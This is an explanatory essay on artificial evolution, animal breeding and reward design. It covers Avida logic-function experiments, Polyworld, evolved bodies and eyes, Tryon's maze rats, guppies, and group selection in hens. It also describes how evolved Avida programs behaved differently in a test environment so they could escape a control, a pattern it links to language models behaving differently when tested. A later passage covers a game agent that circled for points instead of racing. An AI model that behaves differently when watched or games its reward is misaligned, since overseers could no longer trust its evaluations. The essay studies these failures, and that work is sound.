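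Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have been carried along by a useful mutation that soon followed. Two reduced it by more than half. One of these destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had this damaged genome, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU.

The harmful mutation was part of what made EQU work, rather than damage the program happened to carry. When the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, EQU disappeared. Going by the bonuses alone, losing NAND had halved the program's speed. The next mutation gained EQU, worth a factor of 32, but destroyed AND, worth a factor of 4, making the program about eight times as fast.

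The same thing happened in other populations, though not often. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. Two features of the simulated world helped such lineages survive. Newborn programs were placed at random, so a slow program could reproduce if no newborn replaced it first. Reproduction was also asexual, which kept the harmful mutation in the same lineage as the later mutation that made it useful.

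Most of the instructions EQU needed existed before it appeared. The first program to perform EQU in the closely studied population had 60 instructions. The researchers disabled them one at a time and found that EQU needed 35, of which 22 also served simpler functions. Only one of the 35 was new in that generation. Across the 23 populations, the immediate parents of the first EQU programs already performed between four and eight of the eight simpler functions. None of the eight was indispensable, since each was missing from at least one of those parents.

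The programs also solved the problem in different ways, using between 17 and 43 instructions for EQU, with a median of 28. The figure of 17 is an undercount, so it can't be compared directly with the human programmers' 19. That program contained some duplicated parts, so disabling one instruction at a time did not reveal every instruction it used.

### Taking the smaller bonuses away

Lenski and colleagues next changed only the rewards. In one set of runs, they removed the bonus for one or two of the eight simpler functions, testing all 36 possible combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%), compared with 46% when every function carried a bonus. The researchers describe the rate as only slightly lower, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.076). With only 50 populations in the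 comparison group, though, removing the bonuses may well have made EQU less likely to evolve.

In the other set of runs, only EQU carried a bonus, and none of the 50 populations evolved it. These populations produced more different genomes than those that could earn every bonus, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. But a program that evolved the ability to perform NAND or XOR gained no advantage, so selection did not preserve that ability against later mutations.

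A result of none in 50 doesn't prove that EQU could never evolve this way, since it is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, and longer runs might do better. Even 6% is far below 46%, however. The experiment doesn't show how many of the simpler bonuses are enough, because the team tested nothing between removing two and removing all eight.

The designers made the solution reachable without writing it themselves. They did not specify the 35 instructions or their order, and no particular simpler function had to evolve first. But they chose nine target outputs that programs compute in overlapping ways, and attached a bonus to each. In the terms used for Layzell's oscillator, the eight smaller bonuses were shaping rewards. Taylor criticises the study on these grounds, writing that its drive towards complexity was engineered into the environment. Lenski and colleagues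 anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their own control showed what happens without them. This is a fair answer about how complex features can evolve, but it does not settle the broader charge that Avida's design builds in the result.

The size of the bonuses probably mattered too, although the team did not vary it. Twenty of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU also destroyed one or more simpler functions. In the closely studied population, the mutation destroyed AND. An EQU bonus smaller than 4 would not have made up for that loss, so selection would have worked against the mutation.

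Ofria later changed another part of the environment, the supply of numbers for the programs to work on. In the early experiments this supply was endless, and a run usually ended with one dominant type of program. The Avida team then limited the supply and divided it into portions. Each portion could be used for only one operation, and its benefit shrank as more programs drew on it. At intermediate levels of supply, three or four types coexisted, each specialising in one or a few operations. When Ofria repeated the EQU experiment with limited supplies, every population evolved EQU, and in about a fifth of the time. Ofria told Discover that this was probably because several species living in the world at once had more chances of success. That explanation was a guess, and the magazine gives few details of the runs.

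### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

In another experiment, Ofria studied programs under high mutation rates. A program can succeed there by performing more tasks, which makes it run faster, or by becoming robust, so that mutations do it less damage. To study robustness separately, Ofria tried to stop programs from evolving to run faster.

Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, describe how Avida paused whenever a mutation occurred, placed the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise, Avida returned it to the population. This should have stopped replication rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to climb again.

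This happened because the test environment supplied the same strings of numbers every time, while programs in the main world received random ones. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's strings. They appeared not to reproduce in the test, so Avida never classified them as faster than their parents. In the main world, with different inputs, they performed their tasks and reproduced quickly.

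A program needs only some instructions whose effect depends on the input to behave this way, and it need not have any idea that it is in a test. Ofria had set up two opposing kinds of selection. The test removed programs that were fast on the fixed strings, while competition in the main world favoured programs that were fast on random ones. Selection therefore favoured programs that were slow on the fixed strings and fast on the rest. The same worry now applies to language models that behave differently when told they are being tested.

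Ofria first tried giving the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main world. This is close to Jakobi's remedy of varying whatever a controller should not rely on. It removed the cue and helped, but replication rates still rose. Programs evolved that performed the tasks that sped them up only for some of the random inputs. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test by not performing it. Those that passed went back to the main world and reproduced faster on average than programs that never performed the task.

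This strategy helped the program because only new mutants were tested. Half of them might die in the test, but the survivors' offspring inherited the habit and faced no test if they were copied without error. Testing each mutant ten times would have made the strategy less effective, since a program that performed the task half the time would pass all ten tests only about once in a thousand. But one that performed it 5% of the time would still pass in about 60% of cases. More testing would therefore have made the gains in speed smaller and rarer without stopping them altogether.

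Lehman and colleagues do not report how many populations evolved either trick. Ofria had already described the screening experiment to Discover magazine in 2005 as an example of digital organisms getting round attempts to control them.

Ofria finally solved the problem by having Avida track replication rates along each line of descent during the run and remove any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. Copying slowly in a brief, separate test no longer helped a program, because Avida now measured the same copying that gave it an advantage.

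## Whether richer simulated worlds evolve more capable agents

Avida's designers listed the functions they wanted and attached a bonus to each. A designer can instead build a world in which agents need certain abilities to survive, without rewarding those abilities directly. If harder or more varied worlds reliably produced more capable agents, designers wouldn't have to know in advance which abilities to reward. Several groups have tested this idea by changing a simulated world and measuring the brains, bodies or senses that evolved in it.

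### Polyworld and its cannibals

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Larry Yaeger, 1994) describes a simulated plain where food grows and agents compete for it. Each agent sees a strip of coloured pixels from its own viewpoint, and a neural network turns these into seven actions, including eating, mating, fighting, moving and turning. Genes set the agent's size, strength, top speed and network layout, while the network's connections change with experience during the agent's life. When two agents overlap and both try to mate, they produce a child with a mixture of their genes.

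In Polyworld, every action uses energy, as does every neuron and connection. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and its body becomes food. Large, strong agents do better in fights but use energy faster. At first, Polyworld scores agents for eating, mating, moving and living a full lifespan, and it can breed from the best scorers when numbers fall too low. Once a population can keep up its numbers through births, reproduction no longer depends on a score, though some populations never reached that point.

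The simplest worlds in Yaeger's Polyworld produced simple strategies. In a world with plentiful food and edges that wrapped around, the agents ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. In worlds with walls, many agents ran around the edge, where they found mates and the bodies of earlier runners to eat. In a world with a deadly drop at the edges, they spun in tight circles. None of these strategies needed eyesight, although Yaeger had built Polyworld on the assumption that evolution was certain to use it. Agents that sought out food and circled it while eating appeared only later, after Yaeger had also changed how genes encoded the network, so the world alone may not explain the improvement.

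Another strategy benefited from an error in how the simulation accounted for energy. Yaeger calls the agents that used it "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them, and ate the dead. They were most common in early simulations, where parents did not have to supply their children's starting energy. Suppose a newborn starts with 50 units. If those units don't come from its parents, the colony can gain up to 50 units each time it kills and eats a child. If the parents supply them, eating the child returns at most the 50 units they gave it, minus the energy used in the fight. After Yaeger made parents supply this energy, the cannibals survived only as occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world.

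Yaeger found that agents in these colonies benefited mainly from having mates close by, though people often retell the case as one of parents breeding children for food. Similar colonies still evolved when Yaeger stopped dead agents from turning into food. The strategy would have helped the agents somewhat without the accounting error, but the error made it more common.

### More complex brains, with and without selection

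Brains in Polyworld became more complex over the generations, but this alone is weak evidence that the world favoured complexity. The founders had almost the simplest brains the system allowed, so random change was likely to make them more complex. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, separated selection from drift by running each simulation twice. The first run was normal, and the time of every birth and death was recorded. The second run had births and deaths at the same times, but the program picked at random which agents mated and which died. Population sizes matched exactly and mutation was comparable, but in the second run an agent's behaviour could not affect how many offspring it left. The team ran ten such pairs for 30,000 time steps, or roughly 400 generations.

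They measured the complexity of each agent's neural activity with the formula

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, the amount of information in its combined activity. Each term in the sum is the information left in one neuron's activity once the activity of the others is known. For example, if three neurons are each active half the time and fire independently, H(X) is 3 bits and each term is 1 bit, so C is 0. If they always fire together, H(X) is 1 bit and each term is 0, so C is 1. If two fire independently and the third fires only when exactly one of them does, any neuron's state follows from the other two. H(X) is then 2 bits and each term is 0, so C is 2. C is high when neurons do different things but depend on one another.

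For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster under natural selection than under drift. The founders could not sustain their numbers, so a population had to improve or die out. Complexity then levelled off in the selected populations, and the drifting ones overtook them by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead to the end. Yaeger and colleagues explain this by saying that the selected populations had reached a "good enough" solution. After that, most changes to the brain were harmful and selection removed them, but nothing removed them from the drifting populations. Three of the ten selected populations made a second jump in complexity after step 20,000, apparently because a better strategy had appeared.

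The drifting agents evolved more complex brains but were not more capable. *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior* (Williams, 2019), a doctoral thesis that repeated the comparison, found that drifting populations never got better at finding food or mates. Yaeger and colleagues also tried selecting directly for complexity. Mean complexity rose to roughly three times the level in the other runs, but the agents spun in place. The complexity measure did not include success at living in Polyworld, so the experiments could show complexity increasing without a gain in ability.

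Complexity may still be necessary for ability without being sufficient. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved the brains of simple organisms that had to cross a maze as fast as possible. The minimum complexity of these brains rose with the organisms' fitness. A good maze-runner therefore needed a certain amount of complexity, but adding more would not necessarily have made it better.

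Williams then varied the difficulty of the world while keeping its supply of food energy the same. In the easiest of three worlds, small pieces of food appeared evenly across the plain, and agents did well enough by turning in circles. In the second, the pieces gradually changed until they held ten times as much energy but appeared a tenth as often. Agents there evolved to head for food they could see and to follow one another towards it. The third world added red pieces of poison that drained energy, and by step 10,000 a single piece could kill a healthy agent. Agents there gathered in tight flocks and hardly moved forward until they saw food with no poison in the way.

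In ten simulations of each world, neural complexity rose from the first world to the second and again to the third. Williams measured it by feeding random noise into the networks instead of recording their activity while the agents lived, so the more varied scenery of a harder world could not raise the measurement on its own. These results are stronger evidence than the original runs were that a harder world can favour a more complex brain. But Williams did not move agents between worlds, so the experiment does not show whether agents from the poisoned world would have done better elsewhere.

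### Terrain and the cost of a complicated body

Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, asked the same question about bodies. They evolved simulated creatures to travel as far as possible, either on flat ground with good grip or across rows of slippery ice blocks, where a creature could get a grip only by reaching into the gaps. Seven block heights and seven gap widths, each from 2.5 cm to 1.6 m, gave 49 icy terrains. They ran evolution 100 times on each icy terrain and 100 times on flat ground. They kept the creatures' nervous systems very simple so that any adaptation would have to show in the body.

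A body's complexity was measured as the entropy of its surface curvature. A sphere scores zero because it curves equally everywhere, and a shape needs many different angles to score highly. Earlier work found that this measure agrees well with human judgements of which shapes look complex. The score does not depend on how far the creature travels.

Bodies became more complex over the generations. As in Polyworld, this could have been drift, so Auerbach and Bongard also ran the simulation with parents selected at random. Bodies in these runs became more complex than in any of the real experiments, but few individuals survive for long under random selection, so by any given generation a lineage has been through many more rounds of mutation. When they matched the number of reproductions, complexity rose faster under selection for travelling than under random selection. Selection for travelling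 therefore favoured complex bodies, but it did so on both flat ground and ice, and they found no consistent difference between the two.

A difference appeared in a second set of runs, which selected for simple bodies as well as long distances. Creatures were kept if no rival both travelled farther and had a simpler body, so a complex body survived only if it travelled farther than simpler ones. On many of the icy terrains, the resulting bodies were significantly more complex than those from flat ground, but on the hardest terrains, with tall blocks and wide gaps, they were significantly simpler. Creatures there fell into the gaps and could not get out, whatever their shape. Changing the body therefore added little distance, and selection acted mostly on simplicity.

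A richer world favours a capacity only if the capacity's advantage in that world outweighs its penalty. If complexity carries no penalty, it can build up where it is hardly needed, and if a task is too hard for any available variant, selection can act only on the penalty. Living animals need extra energy and growing time for a large brain, but in a simulation the designer sets the penalty. Auerbach and Bongard chose to penalise complex surfaces, while Williams removed the energy penalty for neurons in the runs that repeated the drift comparison. Complexity in those runs followed much the same course as before, so an energy penalty does not seem necessary to explain why it levelled off.

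Whether hard terrain produces more complex creatures also depends on which kind of complexity the researchers measure. In a separate study, Auerbach and Bongard found that mechanical complexity fell in the same environments that favoured more complicated shapes.

### Eyes that suited their tasks

In *What if eye...?* (*Science Advances*), Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved eyes and behaviour together in simulated agents. They varied what the agents had to do rather than how difficult their surroundings were. The 2025 preprint describes three tasks: navigating an environment, telling food from two kinds of poisonous object, and tracking moving food.

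Navigation favoured compound eyes, which have many separate units like an insect's. Agents that had to tell objects apart were more likely to evolve camera-type eyes, according to MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*. Which eye is more capable depends on the task, so these results do not rank the worlds from poor to rich.

Cathleen O'Grady adds in *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* that better eyes needed to evolve along with better brains. A sharper image does little for an agent whose brain cannot use the extra detail. The researchers specified the tasks, and the tasks determined which kind of eye evolved. The heise online news report *AI Simulates Evolution* says both kinds arose "without external specifications", which is true only in the sense that nobody designed the final eyes.

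### Large worlds with no score at all

Aaron Walsman's group at Harvard's Kempner Institute went further than Polyworld in leaving out rewards. Its simulations, described in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), have no scoring stage to get a population started and no learning during an agent's life. A child receives a copy of its parent's neural network with small random mutations, which Walsman calls "the only way an agent changes" in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026).

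The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. Total biomass never changes. Agents gain it by eating, pass some to each child, and leave the rest where they die. In the largest worlds, with more than a million squares, populations passed 60,000.

One experiment used a beach beside the sea. Agents that wandered ashore without a sense of direction often could not find their way back to the water, and their bodies left biomass on the land. In one run, biomass slowly moved from the sea to the land until, by step 125,000, nearly all of it was on land and the population was close to extinction. The last agent died around step 185,000. The biomass on land was also food for any agent that could walk inland, eat and return.

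In a similar run, Bejjani and colleagues gave the agents a compass that showed which of four directions they were facing. The population shrank at first in the same way. Around step 150,000, some agents began using the compass to travel back and forth between land and sea. They cleared the beach of spare biomass by step 200,000, and the population survived for the full two million steps.

In other landscapes, the compass's usefulness depended on the geography. On an island, or on a strip of land between two seas, walking straight east or west always leads back to water. In all four compass runs in each of these worlds, the population evolved inland foraging and survived. No such simple rule works around a lake or a channel, and the researchers suggest that this is why populations with a compass died out in two of the four lake runs and one of the four channel runs.

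World size also affected whether useful behaviour evolved. On the beach, every run with a compass evolved inland foraging in worlds of 256 by 256 squares or larger, while smaller worlds gave less consistent results and more extinctions. Walsman explains that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early by something harmful, which gives useful behaviour time to become established. Even a very useful trait can spread only if the population survives until the right mutation occurs. The main experiments enlarged the starting population in proportion to the area, so they do not separate the effect of more space from the effect of more agents.

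The group also compared agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch of squares with agents that could not see beyond their own square. The sighted agents moved less, ate more and supported larger, steadier populations. They attacked relatively rarely, but with a kill rate of about 75%. This suggests that they evolved to hunt skillfully, though blind agents in large worlds sometimes had high kill rates too. Crowding explains some of those rates, because blind agents sometimes formed clusters and an attack hits every agent in the nine squares in front of the attacker.

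### Whether the ability carried over to new tasks

The experiments so far mostly tested agents in the kind of world they evolved in. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) also tested whether creatures from a harder world did better at tasks they had not evolved for. Evolution changed only the creatures' bodies, which had a spherical head and up to ten limbs. Each creature started with a random neural network and learned to control its body through five million steps of reinforcement learning. Its fitness was its reward at the end of that training.

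Each run began with 576 different bodies. The computer repeatedly picked four at random, chose the fittest as a parent and made a mutated copy of its body. The child had to learn from scratch. When it joined the population, the oldest member left, so a body design could persist only through descendants that also learned well. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations.

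The researchers used three environments of rising difficulty. The first was flat ground. The second had hills, steps and rubble, rearranged for every trial. In the third, creatures had to push a box to a target across similar terrain. Some creatures on flat ground evolved to move by falling forward and catching themselves on a single limb, much like Sims's toppling towers. Those on rough terrain tended to evolve a steadier pair of limbs instead, and those in the box-pushing environment evolved forward-reaching arms that worked like pincers.

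In all three environments, the average time bodies needed to learn to a fixed standard halved within ten generations, even though selection rewarded only performance at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues found that bodies that used less energy learned faster and finished with higher scores, and they suggest that efficient, stable bodies are easier to control. In terms of Price's equation, learning speed covaried with fitness, so selecting for final performance raised both. This is a version of the Baldwin effect, in which descendants sooner acquire skills that their ancestors took a long time to learn. Because the halving also happened on flat ground, it is not evidence that a harder world helps.

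That evidence comes from the transfer tests, in which the team gave the ten best bodies from each environment new random networks and trained each body five times on eight other tasks. These included patrolling, getting past obstacles, climbing a slope, pushing a box up a slope and moving a ball.

After full training, bodies from the box-pushing world did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies that evolved on rough terrain without a box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility or stability, but were about as good at handling objects. With a fifth of the training, the gaps widened, and both groups from harder worlds did significantly better than the flat-ground group on every task. Much of their advantage was therefore in learning quickly. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because creatures in the harder worlds had more to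 learn in the same five million steps, which made an easily controlled body more valuable.

Each environment had only three evolutionary runs, so many of the 50 scores behind each comparison may come from related bodies. Gupta and colleagues also define an intelligent body as one that helps a creature learn the test tasks better and faster, so their claim that complex environments favour intelligence applies only to those tasks. All eight involve moving a body or pushing an object in simulated physics, and one of them, pushing a box up a slope, is close to what one group had evolved to do. The tests show that limbs shaped by rough ground and boxes are easier to use for other physical tasks, but they cannot show that a harder world evolves a better learning mechanism, because every creature used the same learning algorithm and evolution could not change it.

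## Breeding animals for learning, brain size and yield

Gupta and colleagues bred creatures whose way of learning could not evolve. Real animals, however, inherit differences in how well they learn, and breeders can select on those differences directly. As in an evolutionary run, a breeder scores every animal on a test and breeds the next generation from the best scorers. Breeders often also keep a second line bred from the worst scorers.

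Breeding for intelligence this way has two problems. Every test is a proxy, so a line of animals can keep improving on it without becoming better at learning in general. Greater intelligence also uses more energy or reduces growth or survival, and would do so even with a perfect test.

### Rats bred for one maze

In 1927 Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, began breeding from an unselected group of 142 rats. Each rat ran 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley (Tryon, 1942, *Individual Differences*). Tryon then mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other, and the dullest from the dullest. In an account quoted by Hall (1951) in *The Genetics of Behavior*, Tryon says that a mechanical device delivered the rats into the maze so that nobody handled them, and an electric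 recorder counted the errors.

After seven generations, the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped. Further selection had almost no effect, although the rats within each line still varied considerably. W. T. Heron repeated the experiment with similar results.

Tryon put the reliability of the maze score at 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement between two sets of runs by the same rats. But a consistent score can still measure something narrow. When Tryon put 141 unselected rats through a second maze of the same type, their errors in the two mazes correlated at 0.77, so much of the ability carried over. Other laboratories mostly found lower correlations between pairs of mazes, some around 0.5. A team at Stanford found zero correlation between maze errors and the time rats took to work their way out of a puzzle box, and zero correlation between the maze and a task in which rats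 had to learn whether to follow a light. All these tests were reliable, so measurement error doesn't explain the zero correlations.

Tryon concluded that rats have no general learning ability, only many separate ones. A few tests are thin evidence for such a broad claim, but the prediction for breeding depends only on the zero correlations. By Price's equation, if maze errors determine fitness and are uncorrelated with skill at the puzzle box, breeding from the best maze-runners should leave average puzzle-box skill unchanged, apart from chance.

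### What the bright rats were better at

Tests on the two bred lines also suggest that selection changed which cues the rats followed, a narrower trait than intelligence. The psychologist Isadore Krechevsky put 23 bright and 23 dull rats in a box with a lit alley and a dark one, and made the task unsolvable by changing which alley was correct. The bright rats tended to keep choosing the same side, while most of the dull ones chose by whether the alley was lit or dark. A habit of attending to position helps in a maze whose correct turns never change, but could be a handicap when a light marks the food.

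Tryon thought the bright rats were better at forming an abstract sense of the maze's directions and distances. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, suggest simpler possibilities, such as that a rat could learn the sequence of left and right turns or follow the scent left by earlier rats.

One of Tryon's experiments on trained rats bears on both suggestions. He turned off the lights, covered the maze with a blanket, swapped its sections and cut out part of the route. By the third run under these conditions, the rats' errors correlated almost perfectly with their errors before the changes. Swapping the sections should have scrambled any scent trail, so scent probably didn't separate good runners from bad ones. But the turns after the cut were still in their old order, so a rat that had memorised them would have kept most of its advantage.

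In 1946 Edward Tolman and two colleagues used both lines in a well-known test of whether rats form mental maps. They blocked the rats' usual roundabout route to food and offered 18 new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Roughly equal numbers of bright and dull rats took that path. This fits the view that Tryon hadn't bred for spatial reasoning in general, but the test is doubtful, because Duvelle and Grieves found that only 17% of 47 experiments with this kind of maze produced more shortcuts than expected by chance.

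Temperament changed as well. Tryon reports that bright rats were more upset than dull ones outside the maze, while dull rats were more upset inside it. L. V. Searle followed up in 1949 by testing both lines on other tasks and measuring their motivation and fearfulness. Duvelle and Grieves, citing Searle and Krechevsky, report that Tryon's rats differed from ordinary laboratory rats in visual discrimination, rearing, navigation strategy and motivation. A rat that was keener to eat the food reward, or less frightened of the maze, could have made fewer errors without learning any faster.

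It is hard to know which of these differences came from selection. Tryon had only one bright line and one dull line, and inbreeding can make two small populations differ by chance in traits that nobody selected. Heron's separately bred lines differed somewhat in a second maze but not in activity, hunger or brain weight, so breeding for maze performance does not necessarily produce a difference in hunger.

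Hall found a similar side effect when breeding rats for fearlessness. Hall scored each rat by the number of days, out of 12, on which it urinated or defecated during two minutes in a strange enclosure, and bred the fearless line from the rats with the lowest scores. Hall had never scored aggression, but when Hall and a colleague later paired males in small cages, 15 rats from the fearless line started 326 attacks and 15 from the fearful line started 68. Like Tryon, Hall bred only one line of each kind, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

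Another criticism is that the experimenters' expectations produced the results. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that some ordinary rats were maze-bright and others maze-dull, and the two groups then performed slightly differently. The overview *Tryon's Rat Experiment* argues that these differences were barely significant and far smaller than Tryon's, and that no one could influence a run because Tryon used machines. This defends the maze scores well, but it is a weaker defence of the evidence on temperament, some of which came from human ratings.

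### What better learning costs

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, of the University of Fribourg, bred fruit flies for better learning. In 2003 they reported that larvae from the improved lines were worse at competing, whether or not the flies ever used their learning ability. This suggests that the disadvantage came from developing and maintaining the ability. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) distinguishes this disadvantage from an operating cost, which arises only when an animal has to learn something.

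Flies bred for learning also had shorter lives. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that, conversely, flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well early in life. The gap disappeared as the flies aged.

A laboratory breeder can preserve learning ability, even if it reduces survival, by choosing good learners as parents. Without the breeder, the ability persists only if it increases reproduction enough to make up for the lower survival. Suppose good learners are 10% less likely to survive as larvae, but learning helps the surviving adults lay 5% more eggs. Their relative fitness is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the ability declines. If learning instead led to 15% more eggs, their relative fitness would be 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, and the ability would spread.

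Breeding animals to learn faster doesn't always do much harm to their other traits. *What are the costs of learning?* examined parasitic wasps whose ancestors had evolved fast learning within ten generations of selection. Compared with unselected wasps, they showed only modest trade-offs in lifespan, fat reserves, eggs and other features. The two groups' brains were the same size, so an animal can become a faster learner without a larger brain.

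Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues approached the question from the other side by breeding guppies for brain size and then testing what the fish could learn. Breeding for brain weight alone would have favoured big fish. The researchers therefore scored each pair of parents by how far their brains departed from the weight expected for their length:

pair's score = (mother's brain weight − expected weight) + (father's brain weight − expected weight)

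The researchers could weigh a guppy's brain only after dissection, so they let each pair breed before killing the parents. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains that they began with 75 pairs in each of three separate populations and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each population. With three lines of each kind, a chance difference between two lines is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of selection than it was with Tryon's rats.

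After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%.

Large-brained females did better in a numerical learning test. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, as expected if a bigger brain takes energy from other organs and from reproduction. The benefit may also depend on sex, since *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports a difference in survival only among females.

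Researchers disagree about whether the larger brains caused the better learning. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged that interpretation, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) also found, in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained ones.

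However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and their brain size did not predict how they learned it. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that breeding for larger brains also changed personality, producing more proactive fish. This complicates the results because a fish that explores sooner may score better on some tests without being a better learner.

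Selecting for brain size gave a more useful result than selecting for neural complexity did in Polyworld, where the agents spun in place. But brain size and the tests given to the fish are both only proxies for intelligence. These experiments also mostly selected among genetic differences already present in the founding animals, so they worked within a few generations but are a poor guide to whether much longer selection would produce new abilities. A designer selecting directly for intelligence in simulation could remove the penalty for having more neurons and run for far more generations, but would still have to choose a test for it.

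### Scoring the cage instead of the hen

The breeder also decides whose performance to count. Relatives' records can matter even for a trait each animal shows on its own, such as how much a rat runs in a wheel. E. A. Rundquist tried to breed an active and an inactive strain, and for the first few generations chose parents by their own running, whatever their ancestry. In the fourth generation, males in the two strains still ran about equally, averaging 143,000 and 129,000 revolutions in 15 days. Rundquist then bred within family lines, and by the twelfth generation the averages were 123,000 and 6,000. Hall attributes the early failure to ignoring ancestry.

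When animals affect one another's performance, the choice becomes more serious. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* distinguishes a bird's direct effect, on its own performance, from its associative effect, on another bird's. If d is the direct effect of a trait, s its effect on each cage-mate, and n the number of birds in the cage, the effect on the cage's total is

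d + (n − 1) × s

An aggressive hen in a cage of nine might lay 10 more eggs than she otherwise would by keeping the others from the food, while each of her eight cage-mates lays 5 fewer. Her record would then be 15 eggs better than theirs, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers would pick her, even though the cage as a whole lost 30 eggs. If her daughters filled the next generation's cages and behaved as she did, each would gain 10 eggs from her own aggression and lose 40 to her neighbours' aggression.

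William Muir, a poultry geneticist, avoided this by scoring whole cages. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, he housed each father's daughters together in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family based on the group's survival and egg production. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens housed alone, where no cage-mates could harm them.

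That comparison doesn't show what selecting individual layers would have done in the same cages. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment with Japanese quail that comes closer. The breeders restricted the birds' access to food and selected two lines for weight at six weeks. In one line they counted only a bird's direct effect on its own weight, and in the other they added its effects on its cage-mates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the second line gained about half a gram per hatch. The first gained nothing, and its deaths rose by about a third of a bird per hatch. Both estimates are only about twice their stated margin of uncertainty, but a later experiment on the same population confirmed the results.

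Michael Wade had already shown with flour beetles that selecting groups could work where selecting individuals failed. Wade formed groups at random and selected some lines for large populations and others for small ones. After nine rounds, groups from the large lines averaged 178 beetles and those from the small lines averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

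The lines bred for small groups reportedly became more cannibalistic. Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species, which feeds the beetle and shrinks its group. Wade scored each group only by its number of beetles, and eating the young lowers that number just as well as laying fewer eggs, the kind of restraint a breeder might have hoped for.

Selection between groups works best when groups are small and made up of close relatives, few animals move between them, and no survivor of a failed group breeds. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* notes that most biologists consider these conditions too rare in nature for selection between groups to explain much cooperation. A breeder can create these conditions, as Muir did by caging sisters together and rejecting whole families.

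## Video-game agents that scored well without doing the task

Muir got healthier hens by choosing what to count, but researchers who train agents on video games often use a measure that somebody else chose, the score that the game shows to human players. Games became standard tests for reinforcement learning because they need little computing power, often run faster than real time, and already have scoring that rewards skill in people. A person who sees a racetrack knows that the point is to win the race, whatever the score counter shows, but a training algorithm gets only the score.

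### A boat race that the agent did not finish

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people take its aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they expected the score to reflect success in the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

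One agent trained on a boat-racing game found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Circling also scored more points than a boat could get by completing the course normally, so training the agent for longer on the same score would probably not have made it return to racing.

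Circling outscored racing because of the track's design as well as the points awarded for targets. Suppose a full course takes two minutes and has 40 targets worth 100 points each, so a clean race earns 4,000. A lagoon lap that hits three targets in eight seconds earns 300 points, and 15 laps in two minutes earn 4,500. If the three targets were a little farther apart and a lap took ten seconds, the agent could complete only 12 laps and earn 3,600. Racing would then score higher, even though each target was still worth 100 points. Making the targets take ten seconds to reappear would have the same effect.

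Dharna and colleagues make the same point without numbers. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had lacked a lagoon. The arithmetic supports this judgement, but nobody reports training an agent on an altered track.

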